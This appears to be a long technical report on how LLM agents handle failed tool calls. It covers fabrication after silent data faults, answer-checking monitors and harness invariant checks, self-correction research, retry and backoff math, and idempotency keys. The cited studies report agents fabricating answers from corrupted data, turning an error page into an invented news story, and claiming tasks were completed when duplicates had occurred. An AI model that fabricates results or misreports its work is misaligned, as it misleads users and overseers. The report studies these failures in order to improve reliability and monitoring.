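RetryRealistic shows that agents tend to make something up after few retries rather than many. For persistent faults, the table below counts how often the agent retried a call that had visibly failed.

| Retries | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% |

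More than nine in ten of these fabrications came from runs with at most one retry, which suggests that long sequences of retries are not the main source. Kaynar and colleagues instead propose "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and bases its answer on that data. For the two faults that return bad data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 554 of 609 runs.

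Most of the difference between the table's rows seems to come from the faults, so the table doesn't show that retries make agents honest. Partial data is the fault most likely to lead to fabrication, and because a call that returns it never visibly fails, those runs fall almost automatically into the top row. If all 324 of them are there, removing them lowers that row's fabrication rate from 20.7% to about 15%. When the researchers looked only at refused permissions and logins, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

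The grading may explain some of the rest. An agent that repeats a hopeless call until its 20 steps run out gives no answer, and this counts as an honest failure even though the agent never reported what went wrong. The agents that retry most may also differ from the others in ways that affect honesty. Testing whether retrying itself has an effect would require branched copies of the same run, like those of Xiao and colleagues, with retries forced in some and blocked in others. Either way, these figures don't justify recommending retries, since only 10.9% of the runs with three or more ended in a correct answer.

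Repeating a call that silently returned bad data helps only if the fault has cleared. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave agents small data-analysis tasks and corrupted what the tools returned while leaving the source tables intact. In one controlled comparison, agents that had just seen corrupted data started again. All 48 fresh attempts succeeded when the tool now returned clean data, but none of 48 succeeded when the corruption persisted.

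### A monitor that checks the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues next added a monitor, a second model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that watches the agent. Once an error has appeared in the run, the monitor reviews every further step and can send the agent advice, up to five times. It also checks the final answer. An early version asked the model whether the answer was fabricated, and of its 118 rejections, 39 hit correct answers and 46 hit wrong ones. The final version leaves most of the work to ordinary code:

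1. **Grounding.** The code extracts the main values from the answer and searches for them in the tool outputs. If none of them appears anywhere, it rejects the answer.
2. **Surfacing.** If the answer contains no value to check, for instance because it only says that the results are in a file, the monitor asks the agent to state the result and checks again.
3. **Recomputing.** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the code works it out from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that differs. This happens before the grounding check can reject anything, because a correct total need not appear in any tool output.
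4. **Drift.** For the remaining answers, a language model checks only whether the agent answered the question that the task posed.

A rejection comes with advice, and the agent may revise its answer once, so a false alarm need not cost a correct answer.

With the monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama agents gained most. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its correct recovery fell by 5.7 points. The monitor runs on a stronger model than any of the agents, so some of the gain may come from its advice during the run rather than from the checks.

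On partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and a version without the drift check did no better than having no monitor (40.7%). The sales example shows why. The agent reports $32,000, the code adds up the rows that the agent received, and it also gets $32,000. The answer passes because it is correct for the data the agent had. Nor does the advice during the run help much, since it starts only after an error. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted at all. (Other limits of monitors are a matter for later.)

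### Warnings that point to another tool

A check needs outside knowledge of what a good result looks like to catch a truncated or corrupted one. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) get this knowledge from earlier runs without faults. Their software looks for patterns in each tool's results, such as a price that was always positive, a status that was always one of a few words, or an order number that always matched the request. When a new result breaks a pattern, the harness passes it to the agent with a message that names the broken pattern and lists other tools that could supply the data. The agent can ignore the message.

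They tested this on 80 hard ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the kind agents recover from worst on that benchmark. Four models completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the messages and 90 of 320 (28.1%) with them. After a message, the agent switched to one of the listed tools 48.6% of the time and retried the same tool 14.0% of the time.

In follow-up tests, messages without the list of tools did no better than no message, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. Naming the broken rule made no measurable difference compared with a general caution, though the tests could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points. So the agents may have recovered because the list gave them an alternative, even though they understood little about what was wrong. That may be good enough for the user, but an overseer can't infer from the change of tool that the agent diagnosed the problem.

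The approach depends on faults that break a known rule. Panthi and Abdelfattah also tried eight faults based on real incidents that Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, recorded over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system. In one incident, an HTTP error page ended up in a cache, and the model turned it into a news analysis about a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face. The detector caught about 46% of the incident-based faults, compared with about 80% of ToolMaze's silent faults. It found most violations in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. Completion did not improve on the incident-based faults, though about two thirds of the runs already succeeded without help.

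### Letting the harness withhold a result

Even an agent that notices a problem may pass the bad value on. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models corrupted tool results. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted corrupted results from a code-execution tool, they had mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of runs. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that used corrupted search or code results included a warning to the user.

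Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, therefore give the decision to the harness. Their system, SilentGuard, tests results against invariants, which are relations that must hold if a service works correctly. For counts, it uses the fact that the records meeting condition A either meet condition B or don't:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

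Suppose a catalogue holds 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control (the numbers are invented). The agent asks for tumour samples that passed, but the service ignores the second condition and returns 120, which doesn't look wrong. The harness then asks for the tumour samples that did not pass, and the service again returns 120. The count of all tumour samples is also 120. The first two counts should add up to the third, but 120 + 120 is not 120, so at least one count must be wrong. A working service would have returned 90, 30 and 120.

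If the test fails, the harness repeats the call once. If it fails again, the harness removes the number and sends the agent a message that the count could not be verified. It also rejects any final answer that contains an unverified count. After two rejections, it returns its own answer in place of the agent's, stating that the count cannot be determined. The harness only gives a warning for rules learned from past results, since those rules can be wrong.

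On counting tasks with silent faults, seven open models gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time without protection and 1.7% with SilentGuard. Accuracy on fault-free tasks stayed at 84.9%. When the same test only issued a warning, 70.1% of answers were still wrong. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the error rate fell to 18.2% on average, but it ranged from 0% to 59% between models. The rules that Outcome Monitors learns barely helped (72.2% wrong), because an inflated count is still an ordinary positive number.

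The problem persists in stronger models. Without protection, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of faulted runs, a higher rate than the open models' average. With a warning, its rate fell to 11.3%, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna stayed above 50%. With SilentGuard, all three were at or below 1.4%.

These gains consist almost entirely of admissions that the answer is unknown. Correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The overall result is still an improvement if either a correct answer or an honest admission counts as success, but a user who needs the number doesn't get it. Dip and colleagues also tried a version that calculates the count another way. It recovered many true counts on the faults they had designed it for, but on six new types of fault, it marked 49 wrong repairs as "verified".

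SilentGuard also misses some faults, since a fault that distorts every count consistently leaves the equation true. On the same six new faults, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

A simpler check, in which the harness rejects every request with a parameter that the service doesn't list, did better on real services. Dip and colleagues probed 15 public research databases, and 11 failed silently on at least one plausible mistake. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, ignored a misnamed filter and returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. The researchers then gave agents documentation for nine such services with one filter name slightly wrong. The check reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 70.8%. When a request was rejected, the agents could tell that something was wrong and look for the right name.

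## Whether models can diagnose their own mistakes

To correct a mistake, a model has to detect that something is wrong, find the step that caused it, and repair that step. When a service rejects a request because of a misspelled filter name, the model learns from the rejection that something is wrong and roughly where. When the mistake is in the model's own reasoning, it may have to do all three without outside feedback. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction and have studied it mainly on maths and logic problems, whose final answers are easy to check.

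A model can be good at one of the three abilities and poor at another. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested three older models on their own wrong solutions to school maths problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed 29.1% when asked to check and correct its work, presumably in many cases by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% but fixed only 26.8%. The 81.5% may overstate its ability to detect errors, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

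### The 2023 result and the flaw it exposed

Early papers on self-correction reported large gains. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of these gains to the use of correct answers to decide when the model should stop. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds, but the experimenters' software stopped the process once an answer matched the correct one. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this stop signal on school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

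| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with the stop signal | Revised twice, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Accuracy can't fall with the stop signal, because the signal keeps the model from changing right answers. Even random guessing can therefore look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a guesser who tries two of the remaining four after a wrong first answer would fix half of the errors, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 fixed.

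Huang and colleagues found another flaw in a writing task, where the review prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt. When they wrote a fuller first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1. The earlier gain from revision had come from the extra instructions.

### Counting what revision fixes and breaks

Whether revision helps depends on three quantities. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, b the share of those right answers that revision breaks, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

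accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right, and when it revises them, it breaks 10% of the right ones and fixes 30% of the wrong ones. The right answers it keeps make up 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the total, and the ones it fixes add 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though the model is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one.

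Revision improves accuracy only if (1 − a)f > ab, or equivalently f/b > a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, f is the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, and b is the fraction of correct answers it makes wrong. At 50% initial accuracy, f only has to exceed b. At 80% it has to be more than four times b, and at 95% more than nineteen times. A highly accurate model therefore has to be very selective about which answers it changes.

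In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged the answers of ten models with follow-ups such as the title question, and the models changed 46% of their answers on average. Accuracy fell by an average of 17 points, although every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. GPT-4 started at 88% accuracy and changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. At those rates, it would have lost about 9 points and gained only 3.5 even if every changed wrong answer had become right. Some of the follow-ups openly disagreed with the model, so part of the drop probably reflects deference to the user.

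The stop signal in the early experiments kept right answers from being revised, which amounted to assuming that revision never breaks them. Newer work that tests revision only on wrong answers, such as Li's study, has the same problem. In that study, GPT-3.5 fixed 67.9% of its wrong solutions over three rounds of reflection, but there is no measure of how many right solutions the same process would have broken.

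### Locating a mistake and repairing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best model tested, correctly identified the first mistake, or the absence of one, in only 52.87% of cases.

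When the researchers gave a model the location of the mistake, its results improved on all five tasks, with little harm to answers that were already right. They concluded that models fail at self-correction because they can't find their mistakes. That seems broadly right, but a location also reveals that there is a mistake, which is some of the same information the stop signal provided. The location also has to be correct. When the models in Li's experiment supplied their own locations, repair rates fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. The third model, DeepSeek, improved from 5 to 8 repairs out of 30, too few cases to mean much.

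More thorough checking can also produce more false alarms. As Tyen and colleagues moved from asking for one verdict on a whole solution to asking for a reasoned check of every step, the models wrongly found mistakes in more of the correct solutions. False alarms add up over many steps. If a check wrongly rejects a good step 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will reject a flawless ten-step solution about 40% of the time.

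### What newer models can do

Newer models often improve their answers by revising them. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five of them without a stop signal. Revision improved the pooled results on every benchmark, though the size of the gain varied a lot between tasks. The values of b and f in this table are calculated from their counts of changed answers.

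| Model and task | Right at first (a) | Right answers broken (b) | Wrong answers fixed (f) | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 0% | 73% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice puzzles | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert-level exam | 13.5% | 63% | 17% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice puzzles | 84.0% | 3% | 25% | 85.1% |

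In the first task, the model has to set each variable to true or false so that a whole formula is true. Finding such a combination is hard, but checking one only means substituting the values. Haiku changed none of its right answers to wrong ones on this task, but it did so with more than a third of them on the puzzles. Puzzle types that two judge models rated as easier to verify also tended to show larger gains.

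DeepSeek changed most of its right answers on the exam to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, but only because so few of its answers were right to begin with. This looks more like answering the questions again than finding mistakes.

The title of the 2023 paper is therefore no longer true in general. The paper's explanation has held up better, because the gains are largest where a model can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one.

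Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, gave eight of these models maths problems and examined the reflections each wrote after first reaching an answer. Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged or moved from one right answer to an equivalent one, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens (word fragments that models read and write) and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

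Many of those reflections confirmed correct answers, which is not a failure. But the results are not much better when the first solution is wrong. *FoE* (2026) reports that 75.4% to 82.8% of the solutions that followed a wrong first one were also wrong. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the format.

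This evidence excludes corrections that a model makes before its first answer, which reasoning models do seem to make. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) separates reactive corrections, which follow a visible contradiction or failed check, from proactive ones, which start from doubt alone. Reasoning models made proactive corrections consistently, while ordinary models made almost none. Like an agent that waits for error messages, a model that corrects only reactively will miss mistakes that produce no visible sign.

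### Revising compared with trying again

Revision also takes more computation than a single answer, so a fair test has to give the alternative the same amount. The simplest alternative is voting, which means asking the question several times independently and taking the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions. When each method used nine responses, debate reached 83.0% accuracy on school maths and voting reached 88.2%.

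*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) repeated the comparison with better statistics on three small models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters). The study counted every token that a method generated, including critiques and reflections, and compared the method with a vote that used the same number of tokens. In 36 comparisons, no method reliably beat the vote, and in ten of them the method did reliably worse. The vote did better in all 18 comparisons where the model inspected its own work, though not always by a reliable margin.

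One of these methods, Self-Refine, has the model criticise and rewrite its answer three times. In five of the six combinations of model and test, it was exactly as accurate as a single answer but used roughly five to six times as many tokens.

Another experiment isolated the models' judgement by having each model produce eight solutions and pick the best one, while a program found the most common answer among the same eight. The most common answer beat the model's choice by 8.0 and 11.3 points on two tests of the smallest model, but by only 2.0 and 1.3 points on the largest, where the difference could be chance. Larger models therefore seem better at choosing among answers, although rewriting them still clearly lost at 7 billion parameters.

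A third method, Reflexion, retries only when the model judges its own answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged all 300 of its answers to be right, so an overseer looking for retries would have found none, even though 26% of its answers to the easier questions and 54% of its answers to the harder ones were wrong.

It is unclear how far this applies to the strongest current models. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with voting, so some of the gains they report may come from the extra computation. Voting also helps less when a model nearly always gives the same answer, and *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) argues that this is increasingly the case. But for any model, a revision should have to beat a fresh attempt that uses the same amount of computation. İşcan's small code models didn't pass this test, even when given facts from the failed run.

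### The same error under another label

Some failures to correct a mistake have less to do with knowledge than with where the mistake appears. Chat software labels each piece of text by its source, such as the user, a tool or the model itself. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. The "blind spot" is the share of its success that the model loses when the error is its own:

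blind spot = 1 − (success with own error ÷ success with user's error)

Tsui measured a model's "blind spot" as the percentage drop in its success rate when it has to correct its own error instead of a user's. A model that succeeds 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% after its own has a blind spot of 65%, close to the 64.5% average Tsui found across 14 models without reasoning training. These models often had the knowledge to fix the error but didn't use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, probably because their training texts contain many corrections. When Tsui trained a small non-reasoning model on 5,306 such texts, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

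These errors were planted, however, and a model may easily recognise a mistake that it would never have made itself. When Tsui showed models their own real errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to recognise them, rather than because of how the errors were labelled.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested the labels more closely. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning. For each setting, they kept 30 tasks in which the model carried on without correcting the claim, then asked it to audit its work. In some runs, they first added an identical copy of the claim, labelled as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. In ten of twelve settings, the best of these labels increased the rate of explicit rejection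 of the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two settings showed no reliable gain.

Repeating the claim might have helped just by drawing attention to it. A test of this explanation put the copy inside the model's own reasoning instead, and the rejection rate rose by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. On the same maths tasks, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim 16.7% of the time with no copy, 40.0% with a copy between neutral markers and 70.0% with a copy labelled as memory, so the label itself made a large difference.

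The result is narrow because Chen and colleagues measured whether the model named the false claim and rejected it. Final answers hardly improved, because the models often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one. An overseer therefore can't conclude that a mistake went uncorrected just because the record doesn't mention it. The researchers also knew which claim was false, whereas someone who wants to relabel a real mistake has to find it first.

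### What outside evidence changes for agents

Agents can use tools to detect errors, which the models in most of these studies could not do. Suppose the earlier model, which is right 80% of the time, revises an answer only when a test fails, and the test fails for 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones (invented figures). Even if the agent breaks every right answer that the test flags, b is only 0.05, while f is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.814, compared with 0.78 when the agent revised everything. The gain comes from leaving most right answers alone, since the agent is no better at repairs than before.

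Telling a model that it failed doesn't guarantee a better second attempt. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write original trick questions under fixed rules. Software identified the questions that failed, and the models explained the failures and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85.4% of the failed second attempts failed in the same way as before, compared with 74.7% expected by chance. A plain instruction to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, so much of the gain seems to have come from having another try. The exact rates are uncertain because three of the eight models also served as graders, and their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human graders.

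The labels matter for agents too. A tool result comes from outside, while the agent's theory about what went wrong is part of its own text, which models are less likely to dispute. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from its own reasoning about 83% of the time, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from elsewhere. An agent might therefore question a correct error message but keep a wrong diagnosis. A tool label does not solve this, since it raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of explicit correction on maths by only 3.3 points, compared with 86.7 for the memory label.

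The largest remaining difficulty is locating the mistake, because an error message often describes a symptom rather than its cause. Suppose an agent is preparing a sales report. At step 4 it merges two tables and accidentally drops the column "region". The next four steps don't use that column, so they run normally. At step 9, the reporting script stops with an error message that "region" does not exist. The agent could add a "region" column filled with "unknown". The script would then run, but the report would assign every sale to an unknown region.

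Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, study the gap between where an error appears in written reasoning and where it was made. A checker that tests only whether each step follows from the previous ones may accept the faulty step and reject a later one that merely inherits the fault. Their method also tests whether each step can support the next, then uses the place where the error appears as a clue and compares earlier steps as possible origins. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same distinction in a prompt telling a model that has failed a problem to "find the originating step, not just the symptom".

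Besides rereading, an agent can test its diagnosis. If the merge dropped the column, "region" should be present in the tables before step 4 and missing afterwards, which the agent can check with two quick calls. If the column was already missing before the merge, the diagnosis is wrong and the agent should look at earlier steps. An agent that rewrites the reporting script without checking is relying on its own judgement about the cause, much like the models that Huang and colleagues tested, even though the failure came from a tool.

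## When repeating the same call is right

Sometimes a call fails even though the agent made no mistake. If the server was busy, for example, the same call may work a moment later. Repeating the call assumes that the fault is transient, and each failed retry gives the agent more reason to think that it is persistent.

### How the odds fall

Let q be the probability, before any retry, that the fault is transient, and let p be the chance that a single retry succeeds if it is. If the fault is persistent, no retry succeeds. So n failed retries in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ under a transient fault and probability 1 under a persistent one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the fault is transient after n failures:

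qₙ = q(1 − p)ⁿ / (q(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − q)

The next retry succeeds with probability p × qₙ. With q = 0.7 and p = 0.5, the numbers are:

| Failed retries | Odds, transient to persistent | Probability of a transient fault | Chance that the next retry succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 3 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 7 to 6 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 7 to 12 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 7 to 24 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 7 to 48 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

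Each failure multiplies the odds that the fault is transient by 1 − p, which halves them here. If p were only 0.1, four failures would lower the probability only from 0.70 to 0.60, because most retries would fail even if the fault were transient.

The error message affects the estimate of q. A 503 (service unavailable) justifies a high value. After a 403 (permission missing), q might be 0.02, and the first retry would have a 1% chance of succeeding.

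### When to stop

Suppose each call costs c, and success is worth v more than the agent's best alternative, such as reporting the failure now. The next retry is worth making if its chance of success, p × qₙ, exceeds c/v. If a call costs 10 cents and success is worth $1 more than the alternative, the threshold is 0.10. The agent should then retry up to four times, because a fifth retry would have only a 0.06 chance of success. The chance that one of the four retries succeeds is 0.66, and unlimited retries would raise it only to 0.70.

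Under this rule, the agent considers only the next retry, which is enough here because each failure lowers the chance that another retry will succeed. If the next retry isn't worth making on its own, the ones after it are worth even less, and no series of them can make up the loss. An agent that continues anyway is ignoring the evidence from its own failures. Looking only one step ahead is often a mistake in other problems, where a choice that loses on average can be worth making if it leads to better ones.

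### Waiting changes the odds

The formula treats retries as independent draws with the same p, and an outage violates both assumptions. Suppose half of a service's outages end within ten minutes, and an ongoing outage is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has lasted. An agent that retries five times at one-second intervals has run almost the same test five times. If q is still 0.7, the chance that any of the five succeeds is about 0.4%, and if they all fail, the probability that the fault is transient is still 0.70. With p = 0.5, the formula would have put that probability at 0.07, and the agent would have wrongly concluded that the fault was persistent.

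If the agent now waits ten minutes, its next retry has a 35% chance of success. Because waiting can raise the chance of success, looking one step ahead is no longer enough, and the agent has to decide when to call as well as whether to. Quick retries can also use more of a step budget, since five of them take five steps, while one long wait and one retry might take two.

### Backoff, caps and circuit breakers

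Engineers had rules for this long before agents existed. The usual one is exponential backoff, in which a program roughly doubles its wait after each failure, up to a maximum. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the version in the software libraries for Amazon's cloud services, which users currently have to switch on:

delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 seconds, base × 2ʳ)

Here r is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on. The base is 50 milliseconds after a transient error and one second after the service rejects a request for exceeding a rate limit. The random factor, called jitter, spreads the retries out. Without it, a thousand programs that failed together would all retry at the same time and overload the server again.

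By default, the libraries make three attempts in total. After a 503, the two retries add an average of 75 milliseconds, which is long enough for a dropped connection but too short for a ten-minute outage. They never retry an error such as "access denied", which is usually right, but *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes an exception. Some systems take time to copy an update across servers, so a record that an agent has just created may be "not found" at first and present a few seconds later.

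Backoff also gives the service some protection. Brooker (2022) argues in *What is Backoff For?* that it helps with short spikes of overload but only postpones the load in long ones, unless each client waits for one request to finish before sending the next. An agent that makes one call at a time meets this condition. A company that starts a new agent for every customer request doesn't get the same benefit, because new agents send their first calls no matter how long the old ones are waiting.

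A cap on retries can fail when several layers of software each apply their own. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes three layers that each make up to four attempts, so one user click can cause 64 requests to an overloaded database. An agent adds another layer. If the library makes three attempts per call, the harness makes four calls before it passes on the error, and the model tries three times, the service receives 36 requests while the transcript shows three. Amazon usually retries at a single layer.

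AWS also limits retries across requests. Each library client has a budget of 500 tokens (unrelated to the tokens that models read), and a retry after a transient error uses 14. Successful requests refill the budget. When it runs out, the library stops retrying but still sends every first attempt. A model that repeats a tool call normally makes a new request, which the library counts as a first attempt, so this budget can't stop the model from repeating the call.

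A circuit breaker can. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, the breaker sits between the program and the service and has three states:

1. **Closed.** Calls pass through while the breaker counts recent failures. Too many within a set period open it.
2. **Open.** Every call fails at once, without reaching the service, until a timer runs out.
3. **Half-open.** A few trial calls pass through. If they succeed, the breaker closes. If any of them fails, it opens again and the timer restarts.

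Amazon is wary of circuit breakers because they switch a system between modes that are hard to test and can lengthen recovery. Microsoft warns against using a single breaker for resources that fail independently. In the $50,000 ledger case, a breaker on the formatting tool would probably have stopped the calls within seconds, but it would also have blocked work on every undamaged record.

### When a timeout hides a success

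So far, this report has assumed that a failed call did nothing. Leach, in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, separates three failures that can look alike to the caller. The connection may never open, the server may fail midway through the work, or the server may finish but lose the connection before it can reply. Only the first is clearly safe to retry. After the third, retrying without checking duplicates the payment or message. In the earlier example of the $200 payment, if there were a 30% chance that the first attempt went through, retrying would carry an expected overcharge of $60, far more than the price of the call.

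According to *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), such a retry is justified when either the service guarantees that repeating the operation has no further effect, or the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later. A search that finds no payment is not proof, because the payment may have failed, may still be in progress, or may have gone through without appearing in the listing yet. An unprotected retry works by luck in the first case and pays twice in the other two.

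### Checking before repeating

The obvious precaution is to check whether a call took effect before repeating it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper around the tools that does this after an ambiguous failure and repeats the call only if the intended change has not happened. The wrapper also sends an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request.

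The experiment used Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. Calls had a 5%, 20% or 35% chance of timing out after dispatch, depending on the fault level, and the simulations also included partial writes, outdated reads and conflicts. Each method could retry a call once and had 25 runs per task and fault level, for a total of 300 runs across all methods.

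| Task and fault level | Success, blind retry | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, blind retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

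The drop in duplicates is statistically significant in four of the six rows, but the gain in success is significant only in the third row. The comparison is also biased toward the wrapper, because the other agent was prompted to retry without checking. Success rates alone would have hidden most of the problem, since with blind retries at the high fault level, 96% of invoice runs succeeded but 76% contained a duplicate.

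A separate test on the customer task compared the effects of the wrapper's parts. Blind retrying succeeded in about 58% of runs, checking and then retrying in 72%, and checking without ever retrying in 80%. The last two results are too close to rank, but most of the benefit evidently came from not repeating actions that had already been completed.

Stronger models often check whether an action took effect before repeating it, even without a wrapper. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through 25,930 episodes with six simulated services and told them to perform every action exactly once. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for two weaker ones. But when the timed-out request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, the same six models duplicated it in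 56% of episodes, because they checked before it took effect, found nothing and sent it again.

Li proves that more careful checking can't fix this. In one possible world the request has been lost, and in another it will take effect in an hour. Until then, everything the agent can read is the same in both. An agent that completes the task in the first world must resend at some point, and if it does so within the hour, it also resends in the second world and causes a duplicate. Checking can prevent this only if the agent knows the longest possible delay and waits for it to pass.

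When every delay was 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of episodes right. With delays from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour got only 84% right, and episodes took 50 minutes on average.

Giving agents a way to check their writes can even increase duplicates. Writes they could check led to more duplicates (about 30%) than writes they could not (13%), because agents without a check usually asked the simulated human operator.

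### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting an account's status to "active" is idempotent, but charging a card is not. The caller can make the charge safe to repeat by attaching a unique key to the request and using the same key for every retry. The service makes the charge if the key is new and returns the original reply if it has already made that charge.

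When Li let every such operation accept a key, the models attached one in 98% of episodes with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the late-request tests, none of the 432 repeats with the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates in those tests came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

Idempotency keys have limits that depend on the service. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its payment API stores the first response for each key, even if it is a server error. An agent that repeats the call with the same key gets the stored error back, so the retry is safe but futile. Keys can also expire after 24 hours, and a repeat then counts as a new charge.

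The agent also has to pick the right key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and mentioned a second, invalid one. When they called the second key an "alternative key string" in the prompt, Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases. When they called it a "candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40, used the invalid key in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. The larger Sol and Terra models chose the valid key every time.

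Retries that the model never sees are even riskier. The share of Li's episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50% when the harness automatically repeated timed-out calls. The user is unlikely to learn about a duplicate from the agent. In the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

### Polling

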